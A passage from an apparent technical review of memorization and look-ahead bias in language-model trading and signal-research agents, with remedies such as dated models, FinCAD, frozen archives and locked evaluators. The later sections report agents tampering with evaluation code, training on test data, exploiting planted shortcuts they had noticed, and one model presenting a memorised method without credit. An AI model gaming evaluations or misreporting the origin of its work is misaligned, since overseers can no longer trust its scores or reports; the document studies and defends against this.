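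The reasoning uses a simple model of contamination in which a forecast equals μ + γLε. Here μ is the best forecast from information available at the time, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could foresee, L is how much of that part the language model has memorised, and γ is how strongly the memory affects the forecast. If γ is zero, the forecast equals μ, however much the language model has memorised. A positive δ is evidence that γ is above zero, but it does not show how large γ is.

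On 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, φ was 0.141 and δ was 0.162. A rating one step higher predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1. The t-statistic of δ was 3.64, well above the value of about 2 that researchers usually require for significance. In a second application, the model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls to forecast their investment spending two quarters later. δ was again positive but only just significant, with a t-statistic of 2.01.

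Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. On headlines from 2024, δ was no longer significant (t-statistic 1.06), as the memory explanation predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because LAP was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 recall queries about 2024, and a regression can hardly estimate the effect of a quantity that barely varies. The drop in LAP is better evidence, because it shows that LAP tracks what the model could have read. The headline ratings also continued to predict returns in 2024, with a larger coefficient than before, so memory was not the only reason they worked.

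A positive δ could also arise without hindsight. Large price moves attract news coverage, so a model is more likely to have memorized them. If the headlines that precede large moves are also easier to interpret, the ratings will predict better on memorable days even if the model uses only the headline. The terms for company and date do not remove this effect, because it is specific to particular combinations of company and date.

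For a research loop, someone could replace the headline rating with the value of a proposed formula and check whether the formula works better for stocks and dates that the model recalls. This might catch a formula built around a few remembered episodes, such as Kodak's rise, but would probably miss one that the agent proposed because it had read that the general approach worked.

### Changing the data or the date

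If a forecast comes from memory, changing the data in the prompt should not affect it much. When Li and colleagues removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with random ones and altered financial indicators, between 69 and 82 percent of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the agents made little use of the data, but it doesn't necessarily mean they remembered the outcomes, because an agent that almost always predicts a rise would produce the same result.

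Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, kept the data fixed and changed the date. This is the closest existing test to the work of a research agent, because the models had to generate hypotheses. Each of 15 models received US economic data for a given month, as published at the time, and proposed eight trading hypotheses with a predicted direction. The data covered 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. Jia wrote four versions of each prompt:

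- The revealed version includes the date and other context that helps to identify the period.
- The date-only version includes the date without the other context.
- The masked version includes neither.
- The wrong-date version moves the date by 66 months, the distance between September 2008 and March 2014, and leaves the data unchanged.

Jia then compared 11 crisis months, such as those after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, with 36 calm months. Suppose that, with the date shown, 60 percent of a model's hypotheses for crisis months predict a fall, against 35 percent for calm months, a gap of 25 points. If masking the date lowers the crisis figure to 40 percent and leaves the calm figure unchanged, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so the date alone accounts for the other 20.

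This effect was significant in all six models of the 2026 generation, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When Jia gave the models wrong dates, their answers followed the label. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. Recall alone did not produce the effect. Llama 3.1 70B named past market directions up to its stated cutoff, but showing it the date did not significantly change its hypotheses.

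A model can respond to the date without using hindsight. An investor in October 2008 knew that banks were failing, even if the monthly statistics did not show it yet, and a model may use the date to recall the same public facts. Models can also draw on memory when the prompts are masked, since they sometimes work out the date from the data. Jia's experiment also measures only whether hypotheses about a given month are optimistic or pessimistic. It does not measure whether an agent like the one in the running example, which proposes formulas for a whole decade, favours formulas that later proved successful.

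### Uncertain cutoffs, later training and masked names

Comparing results from before and after a model's cutoff depends on having the right cutoff date. Jia estimated cutoffs by asking each model about market directions month by month and finding the month when it stopped committing to an answer. Among seven models with official cutoff dates, the estimate was three to eight months earlier than the official date for five, the same for one and a month later for one.

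The answer also depends on what the questions are about. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on their financial facts fell to chance level after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the same model still named a direction for stock moves through 2023. The two experiments used different facts, and LAP measures how readily a model answers, while Qian and colleagues counted correct answers. The important date for a research loop is the last one from which the model has learned which signals worked, and none of these experiments measured it.

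Assuming too early a knowledge cutoff can hide a leak. Benhenda assumed that DeepSeek 3.2's knowledge ended in July 2024. Qian and colleagues note that its developer has published no cutoff, and they estimate from their results that its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. The model may therefore have known about part of Benhenda's later test period, which would make the measured drop too small.

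Later training can also add knowledge without changing the cutoff listed for the original model. Li and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning two small models on data about the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered, rose from 52 to 72 percent for one model and from 55 to 77 percent for the other. On unseen data, their accuracy fell by about a fifth. A researcher relying on the base model's cutoff would have mistaken the gain on the 2022 data for skill.

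The numerical precision at which a server runs a model can change the result of a memory test. In one of Jia's experiments, running the same model at a different precision reduced the effect of the date from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer significant. A memory test is therefore informative about a loop only if it uses the loop's exact model and settings. Repeating the test is fairly cheap, since a full set of Jia's tests cost $19 to $30 for two mid-priced commercial models.

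The results of masking names can also be hard to interpret. In 2023 Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin compared GPT-3.5's ratings of headlines with and without the company name. As Ren and colleagues recount, the masked headlines gave better returns within the training period. General knowledge about the companies had distracted the model more than hindsight had helped it. If hindsight adds 0.3 to a strategy's Sharpe ratio and distraction removes 0.4, masking that removes both effects will raise the ratio by 0.1, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no leak. Even without a leak, masking can make results worse, because it removes facts that an investor would have known at the time.

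### Memory in what agents propose

Evidence about whether hindsight shapes an agent's proposals is mostly indirect. *From Feedback Loops to Policy Updates* (2026) reports that language models keep producing formulas with similar structures because of preferences inherited from pretraining and prompts. Training therefore shapes what an agent tries, but an agent can prefer familiar formulas without knowing how they later performed. *FactorBench* (2026) compared nine automated methods for finding signals and found that those based on language models did not consistently do better on held-out data. This is some evidence against a large advantage from memory, although the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of memory.

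*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) tested how names influence what a model selects. A language model ranked genes by their relevance to a disease, with and without seeing their names, and it ranked famous genes higher when it could see the names. A second experiment, in which a model chose the 20 most attractive value stocks from about 500 large US companies, suggested the same effect. However, fame is different from hindsight, since many companies were famous long before the simulated date. The test also does not apply directly to formulas, which contain no company names.

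Hindsight can also affect how agents search for earlier ideas to build on. Some agents look up similar signals in a library, using a model that turns each description into a list of numbers. Xia and colleagues warn that if this model learned from phrases such as "a successful high-volatility factor", the search results may already reflect later success.

The clearest case of an agent proposing an idea from memory comes from machine-learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026. SDPO trains the model using written feedback on its failed attempts, such as error messages. The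 agents had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

Before the researchers finished their report, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO or acknowledge that its method built on existing work, but it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that memorization explains most of its score. Without the record of that search, the score could have been mistaken for evidence that newer models are more inventive. Another newer model, Fable 5.1, also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

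The researchers could recognise the leak because they knew which method to look for and it had a distinctive name. A formula that compares a stock's price with its recent average has no such clue. A test for the running example could instead start with a list of signals first published after 2019, including some that later succeeded and some that failed. The researcher would run the agent many times and record only its first-round proposals, before any scores could guide it. If the agent proposed the signals that later succeeded much more often than equally simple ones that failed, that would be good evidence that its proposals drew on memory. None of the tests described here makes this comparison.

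## Choosing a remedy for model memory and for retrieved text

A researcher can test on a period that the model's training data doesn't cover, use a model trained without text about the test period, or make the memorized information harder to use. Retrieved text needs a separate remedy, because a model trained without any text about 2022 can still retrieve a web page about it.

| Remedy for memory | Effect on forecasts | Effect on proposed formulas | Main cost |
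|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only after the cutoff | Removes memory | Removes memory | Short sample |
| Models trained on text up to a fixed date | Removes memory | Removes memory | Weak models, or trust in a vendor |
| Hiding names and dates | Reduces memory | Little effect | Also hides legitimate knowledge |
| Subtracting recalled knowledge | Reduces memory | Untested | Extra computing and access to the model's raw scores |
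| Recording forecasts before outcomes exist | Removes memory | Removes memory | Waiting, and no reruns |

### Testing only after the cutoff

A model's weights cannot contain events that happened after its training. Testing on later data therefore keeps remembered outcomes out of both forecasts and proposals. This works with any model, but little such data is available.

An annual Sharpe ratio (SR) estimated from T years of data has a standard error of about 1/√T. Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

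t ≈ SR × √T

For the t-statistic to average 2, the usual threshold, a test needs (2/SR)² years, where SR is the strategy's true Sharpe ratio. That is about eleven years for a ratio of 0.6 and one year for a ratio of 2. A strategy tested for that long will still fail about half the time, because 2 is only the average. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the average has to be about 2.84, which doubles the time.

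| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80 percent chance that t exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

For a one-year test, the approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval 3.9 units wide, which matches the median width Wang found across 26 runs of trading agents, each lasting about a year.

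The newest models have the shortest clean periods. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares developers' stated cutoffs with measured ones, OpenAI collected some of the training data for its Astra model as late as 6 August 2026. That left four clean months by early December, so a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 to be expected to reach the threshold. Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, has almost three clean years, over which a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough. An older model may therefore be the better choice for a test, even if its ideas are worse.

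The clean period should start after the last training data, which can be later than the date a developer advertises. *FinCutBench* lists February 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The benchmark's own measurement also gave February. The model may still have learned from data from March through July, so a careful test would start in August.

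Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends and adding a safety margin. For Llama-3.3-70B, this could make up to ten more quarters usable. The advice is reasonable for forecasting the kinds of facts they tested, but riskier for proposed formulas, because their questions do not test what a model has learned about which signals worked.

If a developer gives no date for the training data, the release date is the safest substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls it a strict upper bound on the date of any information in the weights. Hosted products can still add later facts through hidden instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's chat product reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

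### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

A model trained only on old text can be tested on later years that have already passed. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. They dated each page by when a crawler saved it, so a page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but cannot contain anything from 2016.

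Models also need example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and examples written today can bring in later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's pages into about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. A script then rejected any pair that used words not on the source page, apart from a fixed list of connecting words. The current model could still influence which facts became questions, but this lets in much less hindsight than freely written answers would.

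To measure the effect of memory, the researchers had the models rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the stock. The previous year's model rated each year's headlines in the clean test, while the 2024 model rated them all in the contaminated test. Buying stocks with good ratings and selling those with bad ones produced a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 in the clean test and 3.65 in the contaminated one. Memory therefore accounts for at most about 12 percent of the contaminated ratio. Some of the difference may come from better language ability, since the 2024 model also scored slightly higher on general language tests.

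Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation, or 0.264 percentage points of next-day return, with a t-statistic of 10.65. They calculated it by regressing returns on the clean rating s_f and on the difference between the contaminated rating s_b and the clean one:

r = β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + other terms

The premium comes from β₂, which measures what the contaminated rating adds once the clean one is known. But β₂ can be positive even if the model remembers nothing about what happened after the headlines. If two people who know nothing about the future rate the same headlines, they make different mistakes, so the second person's ratings add information to the first's. The difference between the two Sharpe ratios is a better guide to the inflation.

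Inflation may be larger in other tests. Ren and colleagues describe another yearly series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose portfolio reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Portfolios based on two unrestricted models reached 1.53 and 1.76. Hindsight could therefore account for up to 38 percent of the first unrestricted ratio and up to 46 percent of the second, though some of the gap may arise because those models read better.

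The main problem with dated models is that they are weak. Pretraining one DatedGPT model takes about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, which is little compute by industry standards, and the models score 23 to 24 percent on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. They can rate headlines but are unlikely to be able to run a research loop. Qian and colleagues tested eleven small dated models and found their financial recall close to chance both before and after the cutoff, so a recall test cannot confirm that such a cutoff holds. Yan and colleagues instead measured how poorly their models predicted the text of news headlines, and the error rose steadily after each cutoff.

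Larger dated models are available commercially. The three in Benhenda's five-stock test, whose results held up in the later period, come from the company PiT-Inference, and the largest has more than 500 billion parameters. They are proprietary, so a buyer has to trust the company's account of the training data or test the models independently.

A research loop needs only one dated model, whereas forecasting from text across many years needs a series of them. If the model in the running example had been trained on text up to December 2021, it could not have favoured formulas because they succeeded from 2022 to 2025. Hindsight would still inflate its discovery scores, but not its scores on the four holdout years. Four years is long enough for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 to average a t-statistic of 2.

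### Hiding names and dates

Replacing names and dates with codes requires few resources, but removing ticker symbols alone is not enough. The blind version of Wang's benchmark also numbers the days, rescales prices to start at 100, and masks well-known people and products in the headlines. It rescales dollar amounts per share too, since a price target could identify the company. Models can sometimes get around such measures. Ren and colleagues cite work in which models reconstructed masked company names and dates from small clues.

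Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent saw real names. With names, returns averaged 1.3 percentage points higher, mostly because the agents held more stock; they did not pick better stocks. This suggests that memory had little effect for masking to remove in that task, so the result does not show that masking would work where memory matters.

Masking is poorly suited to proposed formulas, which contain no company names to hide. A researcher could conceal the market, the years and the names of the variables from the agent, but the agent would then be unable to use the economic knowledge that makes a language model useful for proposing formulas.

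### Subtracting recalled knowledge

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove memory while the model is writing its answer. Their method, FinCAD, works in three steps:

1. **Find a prompt that brings out the memory.** A search program tries different instructions on up to 200 past cases from 2005 to 2015, in which a stock rose or fell by at least 5 percent over 63 trading days. It keeps the instruction that helps the model name the most directions correctly without any data.
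2. **Measure how much the model seems to remember.** For each stock and date, the model completes the sentence "After [date], [stock] stock went". FinCAD compares its confidence with its average confidence for the same stock on twelve other dates. Unusually high confidence suggests memory of that date. Similar confidence on every date suggests a general opinion of the company, which FinCAD tries to leave alone.
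3. **Subtract the memory.** For each token of the answer, the model runs once with the financial data and once with only the memory prompt. FinCAD combines the two sets of raw scores, called logits.

With α as the strength of the correction, the combined score is

(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "buy" 1 point above "sell" when given the data, and 2 points above it from memory alone. With a correction of strength α, the adjusted difference is (1 + α) × 1 − α × 2 = 1 − α. If these are the only options, the probability of "buy" falls from 73 percent with no correction to 50 percent at α = 1. A stronger correction would make the model prefer "sell", even though "buy" scored higher both with the data and from memory alone. Li and colleagues used strengths of up to 3 on some dates, but the agent still bought in the three such decisions they examined.

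The strength on each date comes from the second step. Let H be the entropy of the model's answer, which is 0 if it is certain of a direction and 1 if it considers both equally likely. Let H̄ be the average entropy for that stock and σ its standard deviation across the twelve dates. Then

α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ)

up to a fixed cap, where α_max, σ_ref and Δ are scaling constants. If the model is no more certain than usual, H is at least H̄ and the correction is zero.

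In simulated trading of NVIDIA from 2010 to 2020, an agent using Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without the correction and $237,000 with it. Across five large technology stocks, the correction reduced the agent's final portfolio values by 45 percent on average. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the correction was zero throughout for three of the five stocks and had little effect on the other two.

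These falls in profit do not prove that FinCAD removed memory. All five stocks rose enormously from 2010 to 2020, and the agents could not sell short, so anything that made them buy less would have reduced their profits. Simply holding NVIDIA would have produced $1,379,000. The 2025 results do not prove it either, because the correction was switched off and so could not have done any damage.

The researchers' comparison of models is more informative. They ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund, once for 2010 to 2020 and once for 2025. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.779 without a remedy and 0.846 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.547 with masked names and to 0.482 when the prompt told the models more firmly not to use later knowledge. FinCAD's improvement is modest and is based on one fund, one later year and one run per model.

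FinCAD roughly doubles the computing needed for each token and requires access to the logits, which text-only services do not provide. It can also harm other abilities. At a fixed strength, one of five models scored 21 percentage points lower on a set of school mathematics problems. Because the method needs a named stock and a date, it does not apply directly to formulas.

### Recording forecasts before the outcome exists

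A forecast recorded before the event cannot contain the outcome, whatever the model has read. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) used this approach from April 2025 to January 2026. Each night after the market closed, they asked a commercial model with web search to rate the stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. They collected all the ratings before the next day's open, then simulated buying the 20 top-rated stocks at that open and selling them at the following one.

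The portfolio gained about 50 percent in nine months, against 26 percent for the index, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.43. Much of the gain came from a rising market. After adjusting for exposure to the market and to five common investment styles, Chen and Pu found an average daily alpha of 0.184 percent, with a t-statistic of 2.46. That is about 46 percent a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 83 percent. The result also weakened quickly when they included more than the top 20 stocks, and the lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market.

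Nobody can repeat this test because the researchers always used the latest version of the model, and the web pages it retrieved have since changed. Public trading contests have the same limitation, as Wang notes, because a model released later cannot trade live on the same days. These contests include LiveTradeBench, which ran for 50 days, and DeepFund, which runs a live fund to avoid leaks.

Live tests also need strict deadlines. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used two live benchmarks, FutureX and ForecastBench, and excluded ForecastBench predictions completed after the submission deadline, since an agent could have searched for the outcome. FutureX returns results about two weeks after submission, which is fast enough to compare forecasters. Testing a trading formula live takes much longer, because enough new data must accumulate to form an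 adequate sample.

### Retrieved text

Of these remedies, only live recording protects an agent that can search today's web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* shows that search-engine date filters, which researchers often rely on, work badly. The study took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched only for pages from before each question opened. It collected roughly 100 pages per question, and a language model judged how much each page revealed about the answer.

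| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that contained later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

An agent that reads only five pages would encounter fewer leaks. The rates are also approximate, since the judge agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76 percent of the pages they checked.

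Most of the leaks came from ordinary features of web pages. A missile-test database first published in 2017 passed a filter for 2021, although its owners had added launches up to 2023. A 2016 article was clean, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page described Finland joining NATO in 2023 but gave 2020 as its last update, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the leak. An omission can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that none had started by 2024, which may be what the question asks.

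These leaks can make a forecaster look far better than it is. The study measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, a model scored 0.242 when given only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 when given only pages with strong hints or answers. The usual effect is probably smaller, because a normal search mixes clean and leaky pages and the researchers chose questions for which a page revealed the answer.

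The ranking of search results can reflect later events, as it did in the pre-pandemic results for "wuhan", even after pages with later information are removed. In a research loop, a search for old papers on stock signals may rank the ones that later became famous first, so the order can reveal which ideas succeeded even when every paper is correctly dated. The summaries in search results can also leak later information, because the search engine generates them when the search is run.

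A frozen archive avoids most of these problems. *FutureSim* (2026) uses an archive of 7.36 million news articles and lets its agents read only those published by the simulated date. It also disables web search and download commands to keep agents from getting around the archive.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a system that shows how much coverage is lost by relying on an archive. Its archive contains about 20.1 million news pages that a crawler saved before 1 July 2026, along with Wikipedia articles as they stood just before that date. A word-matching program ranks the pages using statistics from the archive alone, so later events cannot affect the order. FABench can add live web pages after a language model has checked them for later information. The agent never sees the search engine's titles, summaries or dates.

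On 287 forecasting questions, agents with only the archive improved about four fifths as much as agents with both the archive and the live web. The web helped most with questions about technology, health and culture, where the best evidence was often on company or regulator websites.

The screening was good but imperfect. It withheld 16 percent of 302,561 live pages. When the researchers repeated the check on 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found 14 (about 0.5 percent) that had passed but appeared to reveal later information. About 130 pages were screened per question for each model, so at that rate roughly one such page would get through for every two questions. Few of those pages would reveal the answer, and agents limited to the screened web scored only slightly better than those limited to the archive.

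The program that screens the pages should not have access to the answer, because a filter that does can remove good evidence for being correct. Wang and colleagues describe another system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter receives both the question and the outcome. The filter withheld a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast turned out to be right.

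### Trading agents without look-ahead

Wang's benchmark controls the timing of news to the minute, and this turned a simple trading rule's gain into a loss. The rule buys a stock after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and sells it short after bad news. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, it gained 0.32 percent per trade in 2026. When Wang showed each headline only after its publication and traded at the next open, the rule lost 0.067 percent per trade. Companies often publish results after the market closes, so matching by date let the rule trade on news before it came out.

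Wang also checked the benchmark itself with a version of the two-run test that replaced all prices and headlines after a given test day with random ones. The agents traded once a week, and when none of the test days in 2026 was a trading day, the check missed three of the four kinds of leak Wang had planted. When the test days were moved to trading days, it caught every planted leak in all three periods.

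Under these conditions, the agents showed no sign of skill at picking stocks. Exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78 percent of the median run's return. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent. The agents' choices did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same sector, and removing the headlines or swapping them between companies did not measurably reduce returns.

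This is stronger evidence against a large, general advantage than any single run could provide, since an alpha estimated from one run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It does not directly contradict Chen and Pu, whose model searched the live web every night and chose from about 1,000 stocks. Wang's agents chose from 56 stocks and saw at most three headlines for each. The result also does not show what a research loop could find, because the agents traded stocks rather than proposing formulas. The benchmark keeps future data out of the prompt, but it does not prevent the model from having seen that data in training.

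### Choosing by use

For **forecasting from text**, the best test uses a frozen archive and events that occurred after the model was trained. The clean period can be short if it contains many separate events, as in FABench, whose questions were all asked on a single date. Events with a common cause, such as ten stocks reacting to the same interest-rate decision, provide less independent evidence. A study that needs many past years should use a series of models, each trained only on text up to a given date, although these models are worse at interpreting text. Masking and FinCAD are useful additional checks. A result that disappears under either is suspect, but one that survives may still depend on memory.

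**Proposing formulas.** The model and any archive it searches should contain nothing from the holdout years. In the running example, the training data of a capable model and the contents of the archive should both end by December 2021. If no such model is available, an older model with a few clean years is better than the newest one. A researcher who uses the newest model anyway can treat its formulas as ideas to test on future data, but should not count their performance in years covered by its training as independent evidence.

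**Writing code.** A current model is usually the best choice if someone has already specified the formula, its time window, the list of stocks and the rules for excluding data. Otherwise, the model may fill in these details using hindsight. For example, if told only to "remove unusual periods", it may exclude March 2020 because its training data covers the crash. The finished code still needs the checks for look-ahead, and the model needs web access only for software documentation, if at all.

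## Limiting what the agent can write and change

Restricting what an agent may write leaves less code to check for look-ahead, and can also keep the agent away from the evaluator and the test data. Existing systems give agents roughly three levels of freedom.

| What the agent writes | What it cannot change | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Any code, in a workspace that also holds the evaluator | Nothing, except by instruction | The evaluator, the test data, the features and the data sources |
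| One script, scored by a locked evaluator | How the score is calculated | Any test data the script can read, and future values in its features |
| Declarations in a small fixed language | The score, the data and the code behind each operation | Mistakes in the built-in operations or in the source data |

None of these limits removes model memory.

### Free code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents almost complete freedom. Each agent received a small language model, ten hours on one graphics processor and web access, and had to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code or substituting another model. A second language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the original model's score. Some agents still broke the rules, for instance by training on test data.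 When instructions are the only restriction on agents, the reliability of the results depends on how well the judge detects violations.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the effect of technical barriers on agents working on three machine-learning tasks. They compared four kinds of workspace: one without barriers, one with a locked evaluator, one that blocked access to test data during training, and one with both protections. When the evaluator was locked, a clean copy outside the workspace computed the score. A scripted attacker that tried both to tamper with the evaluator and to access test data during training always failed when both protections were on. It succeeded in every other run because each protection alone blocked only one of the two attacks.

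Agents that were not told to cheat altered the evaluation in about half of their runs. None of these changes affected the score once the evaluator was locked. The file logs showed no attempt to read test data during training.

The figure of one half is a poor guide to current agents. Both language models were small and old, and any edit to the evaluation code counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was 0.5 for both models, and each model's runs were split equally between two agent designs, so one design may account for every attempt. The case for locking the evaluator doesn't depend on the exact rate, because the protection adds fairly little running time. It increased the median by 25 to 31 percent for ordinary agents, and full protection added about 2 percent for a control that changed nothing.

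### One script and a locked evaluator

Andrej Karpathy's training loop lets an agent edit a single script while the rest of the experiment stays fixed. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to test whether a locked evaluator is enough. Seven leading agents received small prediction tasks, each with a read-only evaluator and a flaw planted in the visible data. Exploiting the flaw raised the visible score but did not help on a hidden test set.

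The final script exploited the flaw in more than half of the runs. A written rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points on average, and the rate rose for one agent.

Not all of these cases were deliberate cheating, because the judges also counted scripts that had been optimised for the visible score and then did badly on the hidden data. But six of the seven agents had recognised or questioned the shortcut before submitting in most of the runs that both judges flagged. Whatever the agent's reasons, the locked evaluator computed the score correctly, but the score was misleading.

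The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the task. In pilot runs of Karpathy's original set-up, Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating from any of five agents, even when the prompts demanded unrealistic results. They credit the set-up's strict procedure and clear instructions. However, the later tasks used much of the same procedure, so a better explanation may be that the original had no easy shortcut.

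The running example would have the same weakness if the agent's script received the whole price table for 2010 to 2019 and returned a ranking for each day. The agent could not change how the evaluator computes the Sharpe ratio, but the script could still contain the centred average, and the evaluator would correctly compute a ratio of 9. Giving the script one day of data at a time would prevent this leak, but not a leak in the data itself.

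### Formulas that can only look back

A fixed language can rule out the centred average altogether. In AQuA, the agent builds formulas from a registry, a list of approved operators, and raw fields such as price and volume. Guo and colleagues give this example:

f = rank(corr(r, v, 20)) − rank(std(r, 20))

Here r is a stock's one-day return and v is its daily volume. For 3 March 2015, the first part of the formula computes the correlation between the two over the 20 trading days from 3 February to 3 March and ranks all stocks by it. The second part ranks stocks by how much their returns varied over the same days. If ranks run from 0 to 1, a stock ranked 0.9 on correlation and 0.2 on variability scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The formula gives high scores to stocks that trade heavily on days when they rise and whose returns vary little.

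Call an expression backward-looking if its value on day t depends only on data available by day t. The formula is backward-looking because each of its parts is:

- A raw field is backward-looking if the data are correctly dated.
- A time-series operator, such as corr or std, uses an expression's values on day t and a fixed number of earlier days. Each of those values depends only on data available by its own day, so none depends on anything after t.
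- A cross-sectional operator, such as rank, compares the values of different stocks on day t.
- Arithmetic combines values from day t.

Every operator therefore turns backward-looking inputs into a backward-looking output. By induction, any combination of operators does too, so nobody has to inspect each new formula for this kind of leak.

Now suppose that lag(x, k) is the value of x from k days earlier, and the agent wants to use the following variant:

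f′ = rank(corr(lag(r, −1), v, 20)) − rank(std(r, 20))

A lag of −1 day gives the next day's return, so the value for 3 March would depend on the closing price of 4 March. AQuA's registry contains no operator that reads later values, so the agent cannot write f′. Gencay's system has a lag operator, but it accepts only lags of zero or more.

*QBX* (Bai and Bian, 2026) calculates the timing of each value instead of banning all forward shifts. Its compiler, a program that checks a proposal and turns it into runnable form, gives every value an offset φ, the number of days after the current date when it becomes known. A closing price has φ = 0. A lag of p days changes the offset to φ − p, and a combination of values takes the largest offset among its inputs. The compiler rejects any proposal with an offset above zero. In f′ the return has a lag of −1 day, which gives φ = 0 − (−1) = 1, so the compiler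 rejects the formula before loading any data.

This method permits legitimate uses of information about the future. If a company announces today that it will pay a dividend in seven days, the entry for the payment date has φ = −7. Shifting that entry forward by seven days gives φ = 0, which is allowed, but the same shift applied to a price gives φ = 7, which is not allowed.

The compiler rejected all 16 leaks that Bai and Bian planted. They also compared training and test scores for six of the leaks, which exposed none of them. But such leaks were rare in formulas that language models wrote without restriction, appearing in 2 of 1,151. Leakage was much more common in *FINCosmos*, where agents built their own datasets and backtests. This suggests that a fixed language helps mostly by keeping the agent away from data preparation, and less by correcting its formulas.

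### How AQuA fixes the experiment

Guo and colleagues fix four parts of the experiment before the search starts: the data splits D, the feature definitions F, the labels L and the evaluator V. A label is the later return that a candidate tries to predict. In round k the agent submits a specification θ_k, and its score is

s_k = V(C(θ_k); S), with S = (D, F, L, V)

where C is the program that turns the specification into a running experiment. No permitted specification can alter S.

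AQuA contains two systems. One searches for formulas in cryptocurrency markets. The other develops neural networks that predict US stock returns over the next 30 minutes. Its agent proposes changes to a configuration file, choosing the network's components, training objective and optimiser from fixed lists. It can select an approved data split by name but cannot define a new one. Each change produces one new model, so the researchers can attribute a difference in scores to that change.

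In the formula system, the agent must explain an idea before it builds the formula. In a published example, the proposal concerns a sudden fall in open interest, the number of outstanding futures contracts, as traders are forced to close their positions. The hypothesis is that a price rebound after such an event is more likely to fail if few buyers are trading aggressively. The proposal also includes:

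- the economic mechanism, which is that the forced selling has stopped but demand is still weak
- the predicted direction, which is that a higher signal means a lower later return
- the returns that the signal should predict
- the results that would refute the idea, such as a signal that works no better around these events than at other times
- likely ways for the idea to fail, such as the rebound already being captured by short-term momentum.

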